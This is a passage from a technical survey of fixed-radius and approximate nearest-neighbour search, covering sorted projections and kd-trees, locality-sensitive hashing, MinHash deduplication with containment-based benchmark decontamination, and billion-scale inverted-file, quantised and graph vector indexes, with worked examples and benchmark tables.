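*Fast and exact fixed-radius neighbor search based on sorting* (Chen and Güttel, 2022) introduces SNN, which finds the direction in which the data varies most, projects every point onto it and sorts the results. Projection never lengthens a distance, so a point whose projection is more than the search radius r from the query's can't be within r of the query. SNN uses binary search to find the remaining candidates in the sorted list, then computes the distance from the query to each one.

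The SPRK-tree (short for Sorted-Projection Radius kd-tree) combines this idea with a kd-tree. An ordinary kd-tree compares the radius with the distance to one cut at a time. Suppose the radius is 4 and the query is 3 units from a vertical cut and 3 units from a horizontal one. Both cuts are within the radius, so an ordinary kd-tree enters the cell on the far side of both, even though the nearest corner of that cell is √18, or about 4.24, units away. The SPRK-tree keeps a running total of the squared distances to the cuts, with one distance per dimension, and skips the cell because the total, 18, exceeds the squared radius, 16. Updating the total takes a few operations per step.

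If the radius is 5, the ball reaches the cell, and the search has to check the points in it. The SPRK-tree stores the points in each leaf sorted along one axis, say the horizontal one. The vertical gap of 3 accounts for 9 of the squared radius of 25, so only points within √16 = 4 of the query along the horizontal axis can qualify, instead of 5. On 100,000 points in six or more dimensions, the two techniques together required about a quarter as many distance calculations as an ordinary kd-tree.

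Above 16 dimensions, the SPRK-tree first rotates the data so that its few cuts fall along the directions of greatest spread. Rotation leaves all distances unchanged. It would not help with points spread evenly over the sphere, because any 26 directions hold only 3% of the squared length. If the best 26 held half of it, the farthest cell from a typical query would be about 0.71 away, so a ball of radius 0.63 around the query would miss it.

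Some of the speed comes from engineering. The program computes eight distances at once and reads memory mostly in order, which made it up to ten times faster on small sets.

### From 2 dimensions to 960

The table shows the average time per query. In the first three rows, the points are the vertices of artificial networks, and an algorithm has placed them so that connected vertices lie close together. GloVe has one vector for each of about a million words. The vectors in Deep1B and GIST describe images.

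| Data | Points | Dimensions | SPRK-tree | Brute force | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 1 million | 2 | 2.6 µs | 6,133 µs | 2,359 |
| Network | 1 million | 8 | 31 µs | 7,112 µs | 229 |
| Network | 1 million | 16 | 1,057 µs | 11,808 µs | 11 |
| Deep1B | 10 million | 96 | 312 ms | 308 ms | 0.99 |
| GloVe | 1 million | 100 | 4.4 ms | 55.4 ms | 13 |
| GIST | 1 million | 960 | 255 ms | 434 ms | 1.7 |

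Up to 16 dimensions, the SPRK-tree does much better than the worst-case bound. For a million points in 16 dimensions, the bound's n^(1−1/d) term is 42% of n, while the SPRK-tree took 9% of the brute-force time. Its advantage still shrinks quickly as the dimension grows, and the other structures did worse. In 16 dimensions, the ball tree, the vantage-point tree and one of the kd-trees were slower than brute force. On Deep1B, Kiddo, one of the faster kd-trees in low dimensions, took nine times as long as brute force.

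The network vertices and the image vectors differ in more than dimension, so the table isn't a controlled comparison. Bläsius and colleagues also tested points spread uniformly in a cube, with the search radius set to return about 15 of them. With 10 million points in 32 dimensions, the SPRK-tree was about 1.6 times as fast as brute force. If text passages have an intrinsic dimension of about 36, this may be the most relevant result in the benchmark for predicting search speed on them.

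### The exceptions

GIST has ten times as many dimensions as Deep1B, yet the tree still has an advantage on it, probably because GIST vectors vary much more in some directions than in others. Chen and Güttel show that sorting along one line works best on such data and gets worse as the variation becomes more even across directions. In their tests, SNN was about three times as fast on GIST as the same scan without the sorting, but only about 1.6 times as fast on GloVe and 1.5 times on Deep1B. SNN was also the fastest method on GIST in the 2026 benchmark, at 183 ms, though part of its lead over the SPRK-tree probably comes from its highly tuned matrix library.

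GloVe is harder to explain because its intrinsic dimension isn't unusually low. Aumüller and Ceccarello (2019), in *The Role of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality in Benchmarking Nearest Neighbor Search*, measured how quickly the number of points around a location grows with the radius. In a region of local dimension 18, widening the radius by 10% multiplies the number of points by 1.1^18, or about 5.6. The average local dimension was 18.0 for GloVe, 15.6 for a set of clothing pictures and 21.9 for SIFT, a set of image-patch descriptors. On SIFT the SPRK-tree was only 2.5 times as fast as brute force, although that version of SIFT had just 100,000 points.

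The tree clearly skips much of GloVe. In the full version of *Benchmarking and Engineering Data Structures for Spherical Range Queries*, its time on GloVe rises from 3.5 to 5.5 ms as the radius grows from 0.94 to 1.07, while on Deep1B it stays near the brute-force time at every radius. One possible cause is how the data was prepared. Chen and Güttel scaled the GloVe vectors to unit length and searched within angles of 0.30π to 0.34π radians, or 0.94 to 1.07. Bläsius and colleagues use the same numbers as distances and don't state whether they scaled the vectors. If they did, using angles as distances would change little, since an angle of 0.30π between unit vectors corresponds to a distance of 0.91. If they didn't, the vectors would vary in length, and the same radius could take in far fewer points and let the tree skip far more.

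The timings are inconclusive. In Chen and Güttel's tests, a kd-tree took about five times as long as brute force on GloVe, whereas Kiddo was slightly faster than brute force in 2026, which suggests that the 2026 data were easier. But the same library's ball tree was four to five times slower than brute force in both teams' tests, which counts against that explanation. Repeating the test with vectors known to have unit length would show whether the GloVe result applies to embeddings in general.

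### What remains untested for text

The benchmark's largest set has 10 million points with 96 dimensions, and its highest-dimensional set has one million points with 960 dimensions, so each contains 960 million numbers. Fifty million text embeddings with 768 dimensions would contain 38 billion, 40 times as many, and no test in the benchmark has both that many points and that many dimensions. Approximate indexes have answered radius queries on up to 100 million points, but they don't guarantee finding every match.

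None of the sets contains embeddings of passages, either. The closest is GloVe, whose vectors represent single words. *VIBE* (Jääsaari, Hyvönen and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that the datasets in existing benchmarks no longer represent how people use embeddings.

Trees might do better in a search for near-copies. On unit vectors, the Deep1B radii of 0.69 to 0.94 correspond to cosines of about 0.76 to 0.56. A cosine threshold of 0.9 means a smaller search radius, which gives a tree more chance to skip cells if the embeddings are concentrated in few enough directions.

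Running many queries together favours brute force. The benchmark timed queries one at a time, but someone who checks MBPP against a corpus has all 974 queries at the start. As Chen and Güttel point out, a program can compute the inner products for a whole batch of queries in one matrix multiplication, which modern processors perform very efficiently.

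## How does hashing find near-duplicates without comparing every pair?

A hash function gives each item a short code, and a program puts items with the same code in the same bucket. A query then searches only its own bucket, whereas a tree search in hundreds of dimensions can rule out very few cells. Ordinary hash functions give unrelated codes to texts that differ by one letter, so they find only exact duplicates. Locality-sensitive hashing uses functions that tend to give similar items the same code. It can miss a match, but the probability of a miss is known in advance.

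### The approximate near-neighbour problem

Indyk and Motwani (1998), in *Approximate Nearest Neighbors*, introduced this hashing technique for a relaxed version of the search problem, with a radius r and a factor c greater than 1. If some stored point lies within distance r of the query, the data structure must return a point within distance cr. If no stored point lies within cr, it must return nothing. If the nearest point is between r and cr away, it may return either a point within cr or nothing. The data structure may fail with some fixed probability, and building more copies of it reduces that probability.

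If near means a cosine of at least 0.8 and far means a cosine of at most 0.5, the distances are r = 0.63 and cr = 1, so c is about 1.58. A chunk with a cosine of 0.55 to a test item is then a valid answer, even if the corpus also contains one with a cosine of 0.9.

Indyk and Motwani argue that finding the exact nearest point is unnecessary because the choice of features and distance measure is already heuristic. This argument is less convincing for contamination, where returning a related exercise instead of the copied question means missing the copy. A program that looks for copies should therefore check every candidate in the query's buckets instead of stopping at the first one that is close enough.

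### Random hyperplanes

*Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms* (Charikar, 2002) gives a simple hash for vectors, now usually called SimHash. It uses a random vector g, and the hash of x is 1 if g·x ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. The vector g defines a random hyperplane through the origin, and the hash records which side x is on. Two vectors get different bits only if the hyperplane passes between them. If the angle between them is θ, this happens with probability θ/π, so they get the same bit with probability 1 − θ/π.

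A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 36.9°, and a cosine of 0.5 to 60°. Near pairs therefore get the same bit with probability p₁ = 0.795, and far pairs with probability p₂ = 0.667. A single bit hardly separates them, but combining and repeating hashes does:

1. Combine k independent bits into one code, so that two vectors share a bucket only if all k bits agree. With ten bits, the probabilities fall to 0.101 for near pairs and 0.017 for far pairs. With 51 bits, they are about 8 in a million and 1 in a billion.
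2. Repeat with L separate tables, each with its own k hyperplanes, and look in the query's bucket in every table. A near vector then has L chances to appear.

The cost follows from two choices. Among n far points, about n·p₂^k share the query's bucket in any one table. Setting this to 1 gives k = ln n / ln(1/p₂). A near point shares the bucket with probability p₁^k, which for this k equals n^(−ρ), where

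ρ = ln(1/p₁) / ln(1/p₂).

With L = n^ρ tables, the near point appears in one table on average and has about a 63% chance of appearing in at least one. Using 4.6 times as many tables raises this chance to 99%. Each table adds about one wasted distance calculation, so a query needs on the order of n^ρ of them. The exponent ρ is 1 if near and far pairs are equally likely to collide, and it approaches 0 as the probability that near pairs collide approaches 1.

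For the two cosines above, ρ is 0.57. With a billion vectors, that means about 120,000 tables, each with a billion entries. Hashing the query also takes a lot of computation, because each bit needs an inner product, as much work as comparing the query with a stored vector. If no two tables share a hyperplane, the query needs about 6 million inner products, compared with a billion for brute force. If far pairs have a cosine of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the query needs over 800 million, so hashing saves little computation.

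### Better exponents and what they leave out

Better hash functions lower ρ. *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in High Dimensions* (Andoni, Indyk and Razenshteyn, 2018) describes one that divides the sphere into caps. It draws random directions one at a time and assigns each point on the sphere to the first direction whose inner product with the point exceeds a high threshold. As the threshold rises, ρ approaches (4 − c²r²) / ((4 − r²)c²).

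Andoni and Razenshteyn (2015), in *Optimal Data-Dependent Hashing for Approximate Near Neighbors*, improved on this by fitting the partition to the stored points. Their algorithm first looks for dense clusters, which are caps slightly smaller than a hemisphere that hold a large share of the points. It encloses each cluster in a slightly smaller ball and treats it as a new problem. Few of the remaining points are much closer than 1.41 to any query, the typical distance between random points on a unit sphere, so random caps separate them well from a near neighbour. Repeating the two steps gives

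ρ = 1/(2c² − 1)

for any set of points, with no assumption about its structure.

If near pairs have a cosine of 0.8 and far pairs have a cosine of 0.5, their squared distances are 0.4 and 1, so c² = 2.5 and ρ = 0.25. If far pairs instead have a cosine of 0.7, their squared distance is 0.6, so c² = 1.5 and ρ = 0.5. The table shows the three exponents and the resulting n^ρ for a billion points.

| Method | ρ, far cosine 0.5 | n^ρ | ρ, far cosine 0.7 | n^ρ |
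|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random hyperplanes | 0.57 | 120,000 | 0.79 | 12 million |
| Random caps | 0.33 | 1,000 | 0.63 | 460,000 |
| Data-dependent caps | 0.25 | 180 | 0.50 | 32,000 |

Hashing probably can't improve on the data-dependent exponent. *Tight Lower Bounds for Data-Dependent Locality-Sensitive Hashing* (2015), by the same two researchers, proves that no hashing scheme can achieve a better exponent if each hash function has a short description. Without that condition, a scheme could divide space into the regions nearest to each stored point. Every query would then share a region with its nearest stored point, but this wouldn't help, because finding the query's region is the original search problem.

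The figure of 180 leaves out the time each distance calculation takes, which grows with the dimension, so it does not predict running time. The exponent also contains an extra term that vanishes only as n grows, and it can shrink very slowly. For an earlier scheme with a limiting exponent of 1/c², or 0.4 here, Andoni and colleagues give an extra term of order log log n / (log n)^(1/3). For a billion points that is about 1.1 times an unknown constant, so the formula gives little information about a corpus of that size.

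Storage grows as n^(1+ρ), which is about 180 billion entries for a billion points when ρ is 0.25. Andoni and colleagues also give the best known trade-off between storage and time. With storage close to n, the query exponent for the same cosines rises from 0.25 to 0.64, which raises n^ρ from about 180 to about 575,000.

The calculation also assumes that few points lie between near and far. The theorem holds for any set of points only because a point in this gap counts as a correct answer. A search for only the chunks above 0.8 has to compute a distance for every chunk in the gap that the tables return. The 120,000 hyperplane tables have about a 4% chance of returning a chunk at cosine 0.7. If 100 million chunks had that cosine to a test item, they would add about 4 million distance calculations. Common programming exercises probably have the most chunks in the gap, because there are many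 similar exercises on the web.

### MinHash

Developers who deduplicate web text mostly use another locality-sensitive hash, which works on words instead of vectors. It goes back to Broder (1997), in *On the resemblance and containment of documents*. Broder first reduces a document to a standard sequence of tokens, ignoring formatting, punctuation and capitals, and then to its set of shingles, the runs of w consecutive tokens that are now usually known as n-grams. The resemblance of two documents, or Jaccard similarity, is the number of shingles they share divided by the number of distinct shingles in the two together:

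J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Jaccard similarity between sets of shingles is a poor measure for very short texts. "Write a function to sort a dictionary by value" has eight two-word shingles. The light edit "Write a Python function that sorts a dictionary by value" has nine and shares four of them, so the similarity is 4/13, or 0.31. With five-word shingles it is zero. Changing "value" to "key" in the original creates a different task, yet the similarity is 0.78 with two-word shingles and 0.67 with five-word ones. In a document of 1,000 different words, by contrast, replacing a word in the middle changes five of the 996 five-word shingles and leaves the similarity at 0.99.

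Computing J for every pair of documents would be far too slow. MinHash puts all possible shingles in a random order and keeps the first one that appears in each document. Each of the 13 distinct shingles in the example is equally likely to come first. MinHash keeps the same shingle for both documents exactly when the first of the 13 is one of the four they share, which has probability 4/13. The probability of a match therefore always equals the Jaccard similarity. In practice, a hash function supplies the random order, and the program keeps the smallest hash value. Repeating this with many hash functions gives each document a signature, and the share of positions where two signatures agree estimates J.

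Signatures are quick to compare, but there are still too many pairs. Banding solves this by combining and repeating hashes as before. A program splits each signature into b bands of r hashes (r is now a number of hashes, not a radius) and treats two documents as a candidate pair if they agree on a whole band. With similarity s, they agree on a given band with probability s^r. They disagree on all b bands with probability (1 − s^r)^b, so they become candidates with probability

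1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) deduplicates a web corpus using five-word shingles and 112 hashes, split into 14 bands of eight. *RefinedWeb*, an earlier corpus, used 9,000 hashes in 450 bands of 20.

| Jaccard similarity | 14 bands of 8 | 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 0.04% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99.5% |

Both curves rise steeply around 0.75. The second is steeper, but it requires 80 times as many hashes, which a program has to compute, store and compare for every document.

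### Deduplicating a web corpus

Broder reports an early test on over 30 million pages collected by the AltaVista search engine. At a resemblance threshold of 50%, 12.3 million pages fell into clusters of similar pages, including 5.3 million in clusters of identical copies. Language-model training corpora are now hundreds of times larger. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the model's developers first removed identical documents by hashing their full content, which eliminated 66% of the documents. The remaining 12.7 billion form about 80 billion billion pairs. MinHash then reduced the collection to 9.8 billion documents, and a search for repeated boilerplate text reduced it to 9.7 billion.

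The middle stage worked on 32 separate parts of the corpus, so it could not match documents in different parts. If a page has 100 near-identical copies scattered at random, about 30 of them survive. *DataComp-LM* (2024) examines a reproduction of *RefinedWeb* that its makers had deduplicated in 16 parts, and reports that a single MinHash pass over the whole set would still have removed 45% of its 2 billion documents.

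Pipelines also differ in what they do with a candidate pair. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes treating every match in a band as a duplicate and chaining the matches, so that if A matches B and B matches C, all three form one cluster. Broder notes that resemblance is not transitive, since the hundredth version of a paper may be quite unlike the first. One minus the Jaccard similarity obeys the triangle inequality, so if each link in a chain has a similarity of at least 0.8, documents two links apart have a similarity of at least 0.6, but the guaranteed minimum falls to zero after five links.

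The *Olmo 3* pipeline checks the exact Jaccard similarity of each candidate pair. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company Reflection instead uses edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. To save time, Reflection skips this check for some very long documents and highly repetitive clusters, and accepts some false positives as a result.

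At this scale, memory is a problem because an ordinary MinHash index keeps hash values for every document in every band. *LSHBloom* (Khan, Underwood and colleagues, 2024) replaces each band's table with a Bloom filter, a row of bits that all start at 0. To add a band's code, the program hashes it to several positions and sets those bits to 1. To look up a code, it checks whether all of the code's bits are 1. A code that has been added always passes, but a new code occasionally passes too, if other codes have set all its bits. If each filter gives a false match with probability p, the chance of a false match in at least one of b filters is 1 − (1 − p)^b, which can be made as small as needed by using larger filters.

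Khan and colleagues estimate that the filters need 590 GB for 10 billion documents, while an ordinary index needs 46 TB. The estimate assumes nine bands and a false-match rate of one in 10 billion. On 39 million academic papers, their program took three hours and 11 GB, while a standard MinHash program took over 37 hours and 200 GB. The two were almost equally accurate. On test sets of 50,000 documents, which included randomly truncated copies and versions of the same paper extracted by different software, both found between 70% and 90% of the duplicates.

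A Bloom filter can show that a similar document came earlier but not which one, so a contamination check has no earlier document to compare the new one with. *FOLD* (2026) is designed for a growing corpus. It keeps the signatures but replaces the bands with a graph that links similar documents. At 30 million documents, its recall was between 0.94 and 0.97.

### A short question in a long page

All of these methods look for documents that are similar overall, but a leaked test question is often a small part of a page. If a page with 5,000 shingles contains all 50 shingles of a question, their Jaccard similarity is 50/5,000, or 0.01. With 14 bands of eight, the chance that the two become a candidate pair is about one in 700 trillion. The similarity would reach 0.8 only if the page had at most 62 shingles, and so contained little besides the question. Cutting pages into chunks helps only partly.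 Even if the question falls entirely within a chunk of 100 shingles, the similarity is 0.5 and the chance that the two become a candidate pair is 5.3%.

A better measure is what Broder calls containment, the share of the question's own shingles that appear in the page:

C(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A|.

The containment of the copied question in the page is 50/50 = 1, however long the page is. Unlike Jaccard similarity, containment isn't symmetric, and the containment of the page in the question is 0.01.

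Containment is much harder to hash. Charikar proves that no hash can have a collision probability equal to the overlap coefficient, a similar measure that divides the number of shared shingles by the size of the smaller set. Suppose a page contains two test questions that share no shingles. Each question has an overlap of 1 with the page, so such a hash would always give each question the same code as the page. The two questions would then always share a code, even though their overlap is 0 and they should never collide.

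There are ways around this, but they reduce accuracy. *LSH Ensemble* (2016) describes a method that pads every stored set with made-up elements. If all the sets are then the same size, Jaccard similarity increases with containment. But with sets of 5,000 elements, the copied question still scores only 0.01, and finding it 95% of the time takes about 300 bands of one hash each. A page that shares only ten of the question's 50 shingles would then also turn up 45% of the time.

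Broder's own method instead samples shingles by keeping those whose hash is divisible by some number. This number grows with the length of the document to limit storage, and is 32 for a page of 5,000 shingles. The sample then includes on average only one or two of the question's 50 shingles, and about 20% of the time it includes none. Broder warns that estimates are error-prone when a very short document is compared with a much longer one.

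Decontamination can avoid estimating containment because benchmarks are small enough for a program to store every n-gram of every test item and check each training document against the list. Reflection does this with 13-grams, and removes a document if it contains at least 30% of the distinct 13-grams of any test item. A 62-token question has 50 13-grams, so copying 27 consecutive tokens of it is enough for a document to be removed. The statement of the dictionary task is shorter than 13 tokens, so this check can find the task only if the stored item also includes its code or test cases.

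The check is also sensitive to small edits, because changing one token alters every shingle that includes it. Replacing every thirteenth token of the 62-token question, only four tokens in total, leaves no 13-gram intact, so the containment falls from 1 to 0. With five-token shingles, the same edits would leave 38 of 58 (66%) intact, but shorter shingles also match more unrelated text by chance.

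No choice of length helps with a real paraphrase. The reworded copy of the dictionary task, about players and their scores, shares no words with the original, so the Jaccard similarity and containment are zero even for single words. Hashing the embeddings, for example with random hyperplanes, could still find the passage if the embedding model places the two texts close together.

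## How do graph and compressed indexes search very large sets of vectors?

Random-hyperplane hashing misses near vectors at a calculable rate, but keeping that rate low may take many tables, each with an entry for every vector. Most large vector-search systems instead group the vectors into clusters or link them into a graph, and search only the parts likely to contain the neighbours. Their recall is measured by experiment, and nobody has proved a useful bound on it for most of these systems.

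Memory is the main constraint. An embedding with 1,024 numbers at two bytes each takes 2,048 bytes, so 50 million of them take about 100 GB, which fits in the memory of one server. A billion take about 2 TB, so large systems often compress the vectors.

### Searching only the nearest clusters

An inverted-file index divides the vectors into clusters and keeps a list of the vectors in each. The clusters usually come from k-means, which alternates between assigning each vector to its nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the mean of its vectors. A search compares the query with every centre, then checks only the vectors in the lists of the few nearest centres.

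The eight points from the kd-tree example show what can go wrong:

A (1, 6), B (2, 3), C (3, 8), D (4, 1), E (5, 5), F (6, 7), G (7, 2), H (8, 4).

With three clusters, k-means can produce {A, C, F}, {B, D} and {E, G, H}, with centres at (3.3, 7), (3, 2) and (6.7, 3.7). The point nearest to the query (5, 6) is E, at distance 1. But the nearest centre belongs to {A, C, F}, so searching only that cluster's list returns F, at distance 1.41. Searching the lists of the two nearest clusters finds E.

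Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *InSituANN*, divided a billion SIFT image descriptors into 524,288 lists of about 1,900 vectors each. In one test, searching 96 lists per query, which hold about 183,000 vectors or 0.02% of the set, found 92% of the true ten nearest neighbours. Comparing the query with every list's centre takes more distance calculations than searching the 96 lists, but a graphics processor (GPU) does them very quickly in batches.

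### Product quantisation

Product quantisation cuts each vector into parts and replaces each part with the nearest entry in a codebook, a short list of typical values for that part. For example, the vector x = (0.9, 0.2, −0.1, 0.8) can be cut into two halves that share a codebook of four entries: (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The nearest entries are (1, 0) for the first half and (0, 1) for the second. The index stores only the positions of those two entries in the codebook, which take two bits each, and treats x as (1, 0, 0, 1).

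For the query q = (0.8, 0.6, 0, 1), the program first computes the squared distance from each half of q to each entry:

| | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of q | 0.4 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Second half of q | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

It can then estimate the squared distance to any stored vector by looking up one number for each half of the vector and adding the two. For x the estimate is 0.4 + 0 = 0.4, but the true value is 0.22. Errors like this can put vectors in the wrong order when they are ranked by estimated distance.

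A vector of 1,024 numbers might have 64 parts of 16 numbers each. With 256 entries in each codebook, each part takes one byte, so the code takes 64 bytes instead of 2,048. An estimate takes 64 look-ups instead of 1,024 multiplications.

Two refinements reduce the error. Inside an inverted-file index, the code can describe a vector's offset from its cluster centre, which varies less than the vector itself. The search can also use the estimated distances only to choose a shortlist. Xu and colleagues keep the 512 candidates with the smallest estimated distances and rank them by exact distances to the original vectors. This requires storing the originals, and the search misses any near-copy left off the shortlist. On embeddings of web documents, the shortlist became unreliable at lower recall than on image data, and scanning the uncompressed vectors reached the highest recall.

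### RaBitQ and its error bound

The error of product quantisation depends on how well the codebooks fit the data, and a vector unlike the rest may fit badly. RaBitQ, which Gao and Long introduced in 2024, uses no learned codebook and has an error bound that holds for any data. It encodes a vector in three steps:

1. Subtract the cluster centre and scale the result to length one.
2. Apply a random rotation, the same one for the whole index.
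3. Store the sign of each coordinate, plus two ordinary numbers that the distance formula needs.

The rotation makes it very unlikely that a few coordinates hold most of the vector's length, in which case the signs would reveal little about it. Let u be the stored vector and v the query after the first two steps. From the formulas that He, Ye and colleagues (2026) give in *Ascend-RaBitQ*, the estimate of their inner product simplifies to

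(sign(u₁)v₁ + … + sign(u_D)v_D) / (|u₁| + … + |u_D|),

where D is the number of dimensions. For u = (0.7, −0.5, 0.1, 0.5) and v = (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5), this gives 1/1.8, or 0.56, while the true inner product is 0.8. Such large errors are typical of four dimensions. As *SAQ* (2025) notes, the error is at most of order 1/√D with high probability.

Later versions store several bits per coordinate. *RaanA* (2025) gives an empirical limit on the error for unit vectors of 5.75 / (√D · 2^b), where D is the number of dimensions and b is the number of bits per coordinate. In 1,024 dimensions, the limit is 0.09 with one bit and 0.011 with four.

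A search can safely discard most candidates if it has a bound on the error in its distance estimates. Suppose the query and a stored vector are both 0.6 from the cluster centre. An error of 0.09 in the inner product changes the estimated squared distance by 2 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.09, or about 0.065. If the tenth-best squared distance so far is 0.4, the search can skip any vector whose estimate is above 0.465. *RaBitQ-SSD* (2026) describes this kind of pruning. The bound can fail, but the probability of failure falls very quickly as the margin widens.

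This doesn't make the whole search reliable, because the bound applies only to codes that the search reads. In the eight-point example, E was in a list that the search never opened.

### Walking through a graph

A graph index links each point to a small number of others. A search walks along these links towards the query and keeps a list of the L closest points it has seen:

1. Put a fixed starting point on the list.
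2. Visit the closest point on the list that the walk has not yet visited, and compute the query's distance to every point it links to.
3. Add those points to the list and keep only the L closest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the walk has visited every point on the list.

The result depends on the links. Linking each point to its nearest neighbours alone can leave clusters cut off from one another, so most graph indexes prefer links in different directions. To choose links for E, the program sorts the other seven points by distance and links E to the nearest, F. It then drops C, because C is closer to F than to E, and a walk can reach it through F. The next link goes to H, which eliminates G, and the third goes to B, which eliminates A and D. The same rule, applied to every point, gives these links:

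| Point | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links to | B, C | A, D, E | A, F | B, G | B, F, H | C, E | D, H | E, G |

For the query (5, 2) with L = 2, the search starts at E, the point closest to the mean. E is at distance 3 from the query. E links to B (3.2), H (3.6) and F (5.1), so the list becomes E, B. The search then visits B and finds D (1.4) and A (5.7), so the list becomes D, E. From D it finds G (2), which replaces E. From G it finds nothing closer, so it stops with D and G, the two points nearest the query.

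With L = 1 the search fails. All three of E's links lead away from the query, so the walk stops at E even though D and G are closer. A longer list lets the walk pass through a worse point to reach a better one, but requires more distance calculations. In practice, lists hold tens or hundreds of points.

A graph built by this rule with every other point as a candidate is called a *monotonic relative neighbourhood graph*. In *RNSG*, Zou, Yin and colleagues (2026) cite a proof that a walk on it from any stored point finds that point's nearest neighbour. The query (5, 2) is not a stored point, so the failure at E doesn't contradict the proof. Building the exact graph takes time of order n³, and practical indexes only approximate it.

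HNSW (Hierarchical Navigable Small World) inserts the points one at a time. For each one, it searches the graph built so far for candidate neighbours, applies the rule to them, and limits the number of links. It also copies a random fraction of the points into a sparser layer above, a fraction of those into a third layer, and so on. A search starts in the top layer, where links are long, and moves down a layer whenever it can get no closer to the query.

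DiskANN uses a single-layer graph called Vamana. It starts with random links and goes through all the points twice. For each point, it searches the current graph for that point and chooses new links from the points the search visited. Its rule keeps more links than HNSW's because it drops a candidate only if the candidate is more than α times closer to a linked point than to the point being linked. With α = 2, E would keep its links to all seven other points, and the walk with L = 1 would reach D in one step.

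### Memory and disk

The table shows the storage for vectors with 1,024 dimensions. The graph row assumes 64 links per point at four bytes each.

| Stored for each vector | Bytes | 50 million | One billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vector, two bytes per number | 2,048 | 102 GB | 2.05 TB |
| Graph links | 256 | 13 GB | 256 GB |
| RaBitQ code, one bit per number | 136 | 6.8 GB | 136 GB |
| Product-quantisation code, 64 parts | 64 | 3.2 GB | 64 GB |

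HNSW normally keeps vectors and links in memory. Ni, Xu and colleagues (2023) estimate in *DiskANN++* that this takes about 800 GB for a billion vectors with only 128 dimensions. Xu and colleagues tried to build an HNSW index for 1.4 billion web-document embeddings on a server with about 1 TB of memory. The build ran out of memory after nearly 32 hours, with 73% of the embeddings inserted.

DiskANN keeps only the product-quantisation codes in memory, and stores each point's full vector and links together on a solid-state drive. It uses the codes to choose which point to visit next, then reads that point's record from the drive to get its links and calculate its exact distance from the query. A billion vectors would need 64 GB of memory for the codes and about 2.3 TB of disk. This design slows the search because each step has to wait for the drive, which Ni and colleagues put at more than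 ten times slower than memory.

### Results at a billion vectors and beyond

The table lists recent results on a billion or more vectors. Recall@10 is the average index recall for the ten nearest neighbours, and Recall@5 is the same for five. DSPANN is an older distributed index that assigns whole clusters to servers.

*NeuRoute* (Wang, Wang and Xu, 2026) trained a small neural network to sort vectors into buckets, then clustered the vectors within each bucket. *Scalable Distributed Vector Search via Accuracy Preserving Index Construction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a system called SPIRE on data from a web search engine.

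| Study | Data | Dimensions | Hardware | Recall | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Wang and Xu | 1 billion image descriptors | 128 | One server | Recall@10 of 0.903 | 2,414 queries a second |
| Xu, Liu and colleagues | 1 billion image descriptors | 128 | One RTX 5090 GPU, 1 TB of memory | Recall@10 of at least 0.95 | 2.6 to 4.6 times DiskANN |
| Xu, Liu and colleagues | 1.4 billion web documents | 100 | The same | Recall@10 of about 0.9 | Milliseconds per batch |
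| Xu, Zhang and colleagues | 8 billion web documents | 384 | 46 servers | Recall@5 of 0.9 | 9.6 times DSPANN |

At 2,414 queries a second, searching for all 974 MBPP tasks would take less than half a second. Building an index takes longer, but Xu, Liu and colleagues indexed the billion image descriptors in 5.2 minutes, compared with 30.4 hours for HNSW on the same server. They found the cluster centres from a sample of five million vectors and used a small graph over the centres to find the right list for each vector.

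Compression can fit a billion-vector index on a single accelerator. A system built by He and colleagues stored one-bit RaBitQ codes for the billion image descriptors in 20 GB on a Huawei chip and kept the original vectors in the host computer's memory. It answered queries about 12 times as fast as the fastest RaBitQ program they tested on ordinary processors.

Graphs are hard to divide among servers. When Xu, Zhang and colleagues split an HNSW graph of 100 million vectors across five servers, over 80% of the steps in a search needed data from another server. Dividing the vectors into large clusters avoids these steps, but a query's nearest neighbours may then be spread over several clusters. With a billion vectors in five large partitions, DSPANN had to search four of them to reach a Recall@5 of 0.9. SPIRE groups the vectors into clusters of about ten, then clusters their centres, and repeats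 this until the top level fits on one server. A query reads at most 256 clusters at each level. In a simulation with about a trillion vectors, the index needed six levels, and a query took 16 milliseconds on average.

Another approach keeps the graph whole and passes the query from server to server. *Passing the Baton* (Dang, Landrum and Birman, 2025) reports a recall of 0.95 and a mean response time below 3 milliseconds on sets of a billion vectors, using ten servers.

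The two web-document sets consist of text embeddings, so billion-scale search does work on text. However, they store only one byte per number. SPIRE's vectors take 384 bytes each, less than a fifth of the 2,048 bytes in the memory table. The whole set still takes about 3 TB, compared with about 2 TB for a billion 2,048-byte vectors, so the amount of data is unlikely to be an obstacle. Recall at 1,024 dimensions is less certain, because the text sets with 768 to 1,536 dimensions in these studies hold at most 10 million vectors.

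### Where graph searches fail

A graph index with good average recall on benchmark data can still give very bad results on other data. Indyk and Xu (2023), in *Worst-case Performance of Popular Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Implementations*, built sets of points in the plane on which popular graph indexes perform badly. In one set of a million points, a large square grid holds 80% of the points and two small grids hold 10% each. The query's five nearest neighbours lie outside all three grids. Of the two small grids, only the one farther from the query has links to them. A search that enters the closer grid has to visit all 100,000 of its points before moving to the other.

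In most runs, DiskANN found none of the five nearest neighbours unless its search list held about 100,000 points, or 10% of the set. A typical list for a set of this size holds 125. HNSW and a related index, NSG, failed in much the same way on a similar set. Across ten graph programs, with lists a tenth as long as the data, the average Recall@5 (the share of the five nearest neighbours found) ranged from 0 to 0.42.

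The slow version of DiskANN's construction method does have a guarantee. It considers every other point as a candidate link for each point, instead of only those that a search visited. In the resulting graph, for any point p and any target, p links either to the target or to a point at least α times closer to the target than p is.

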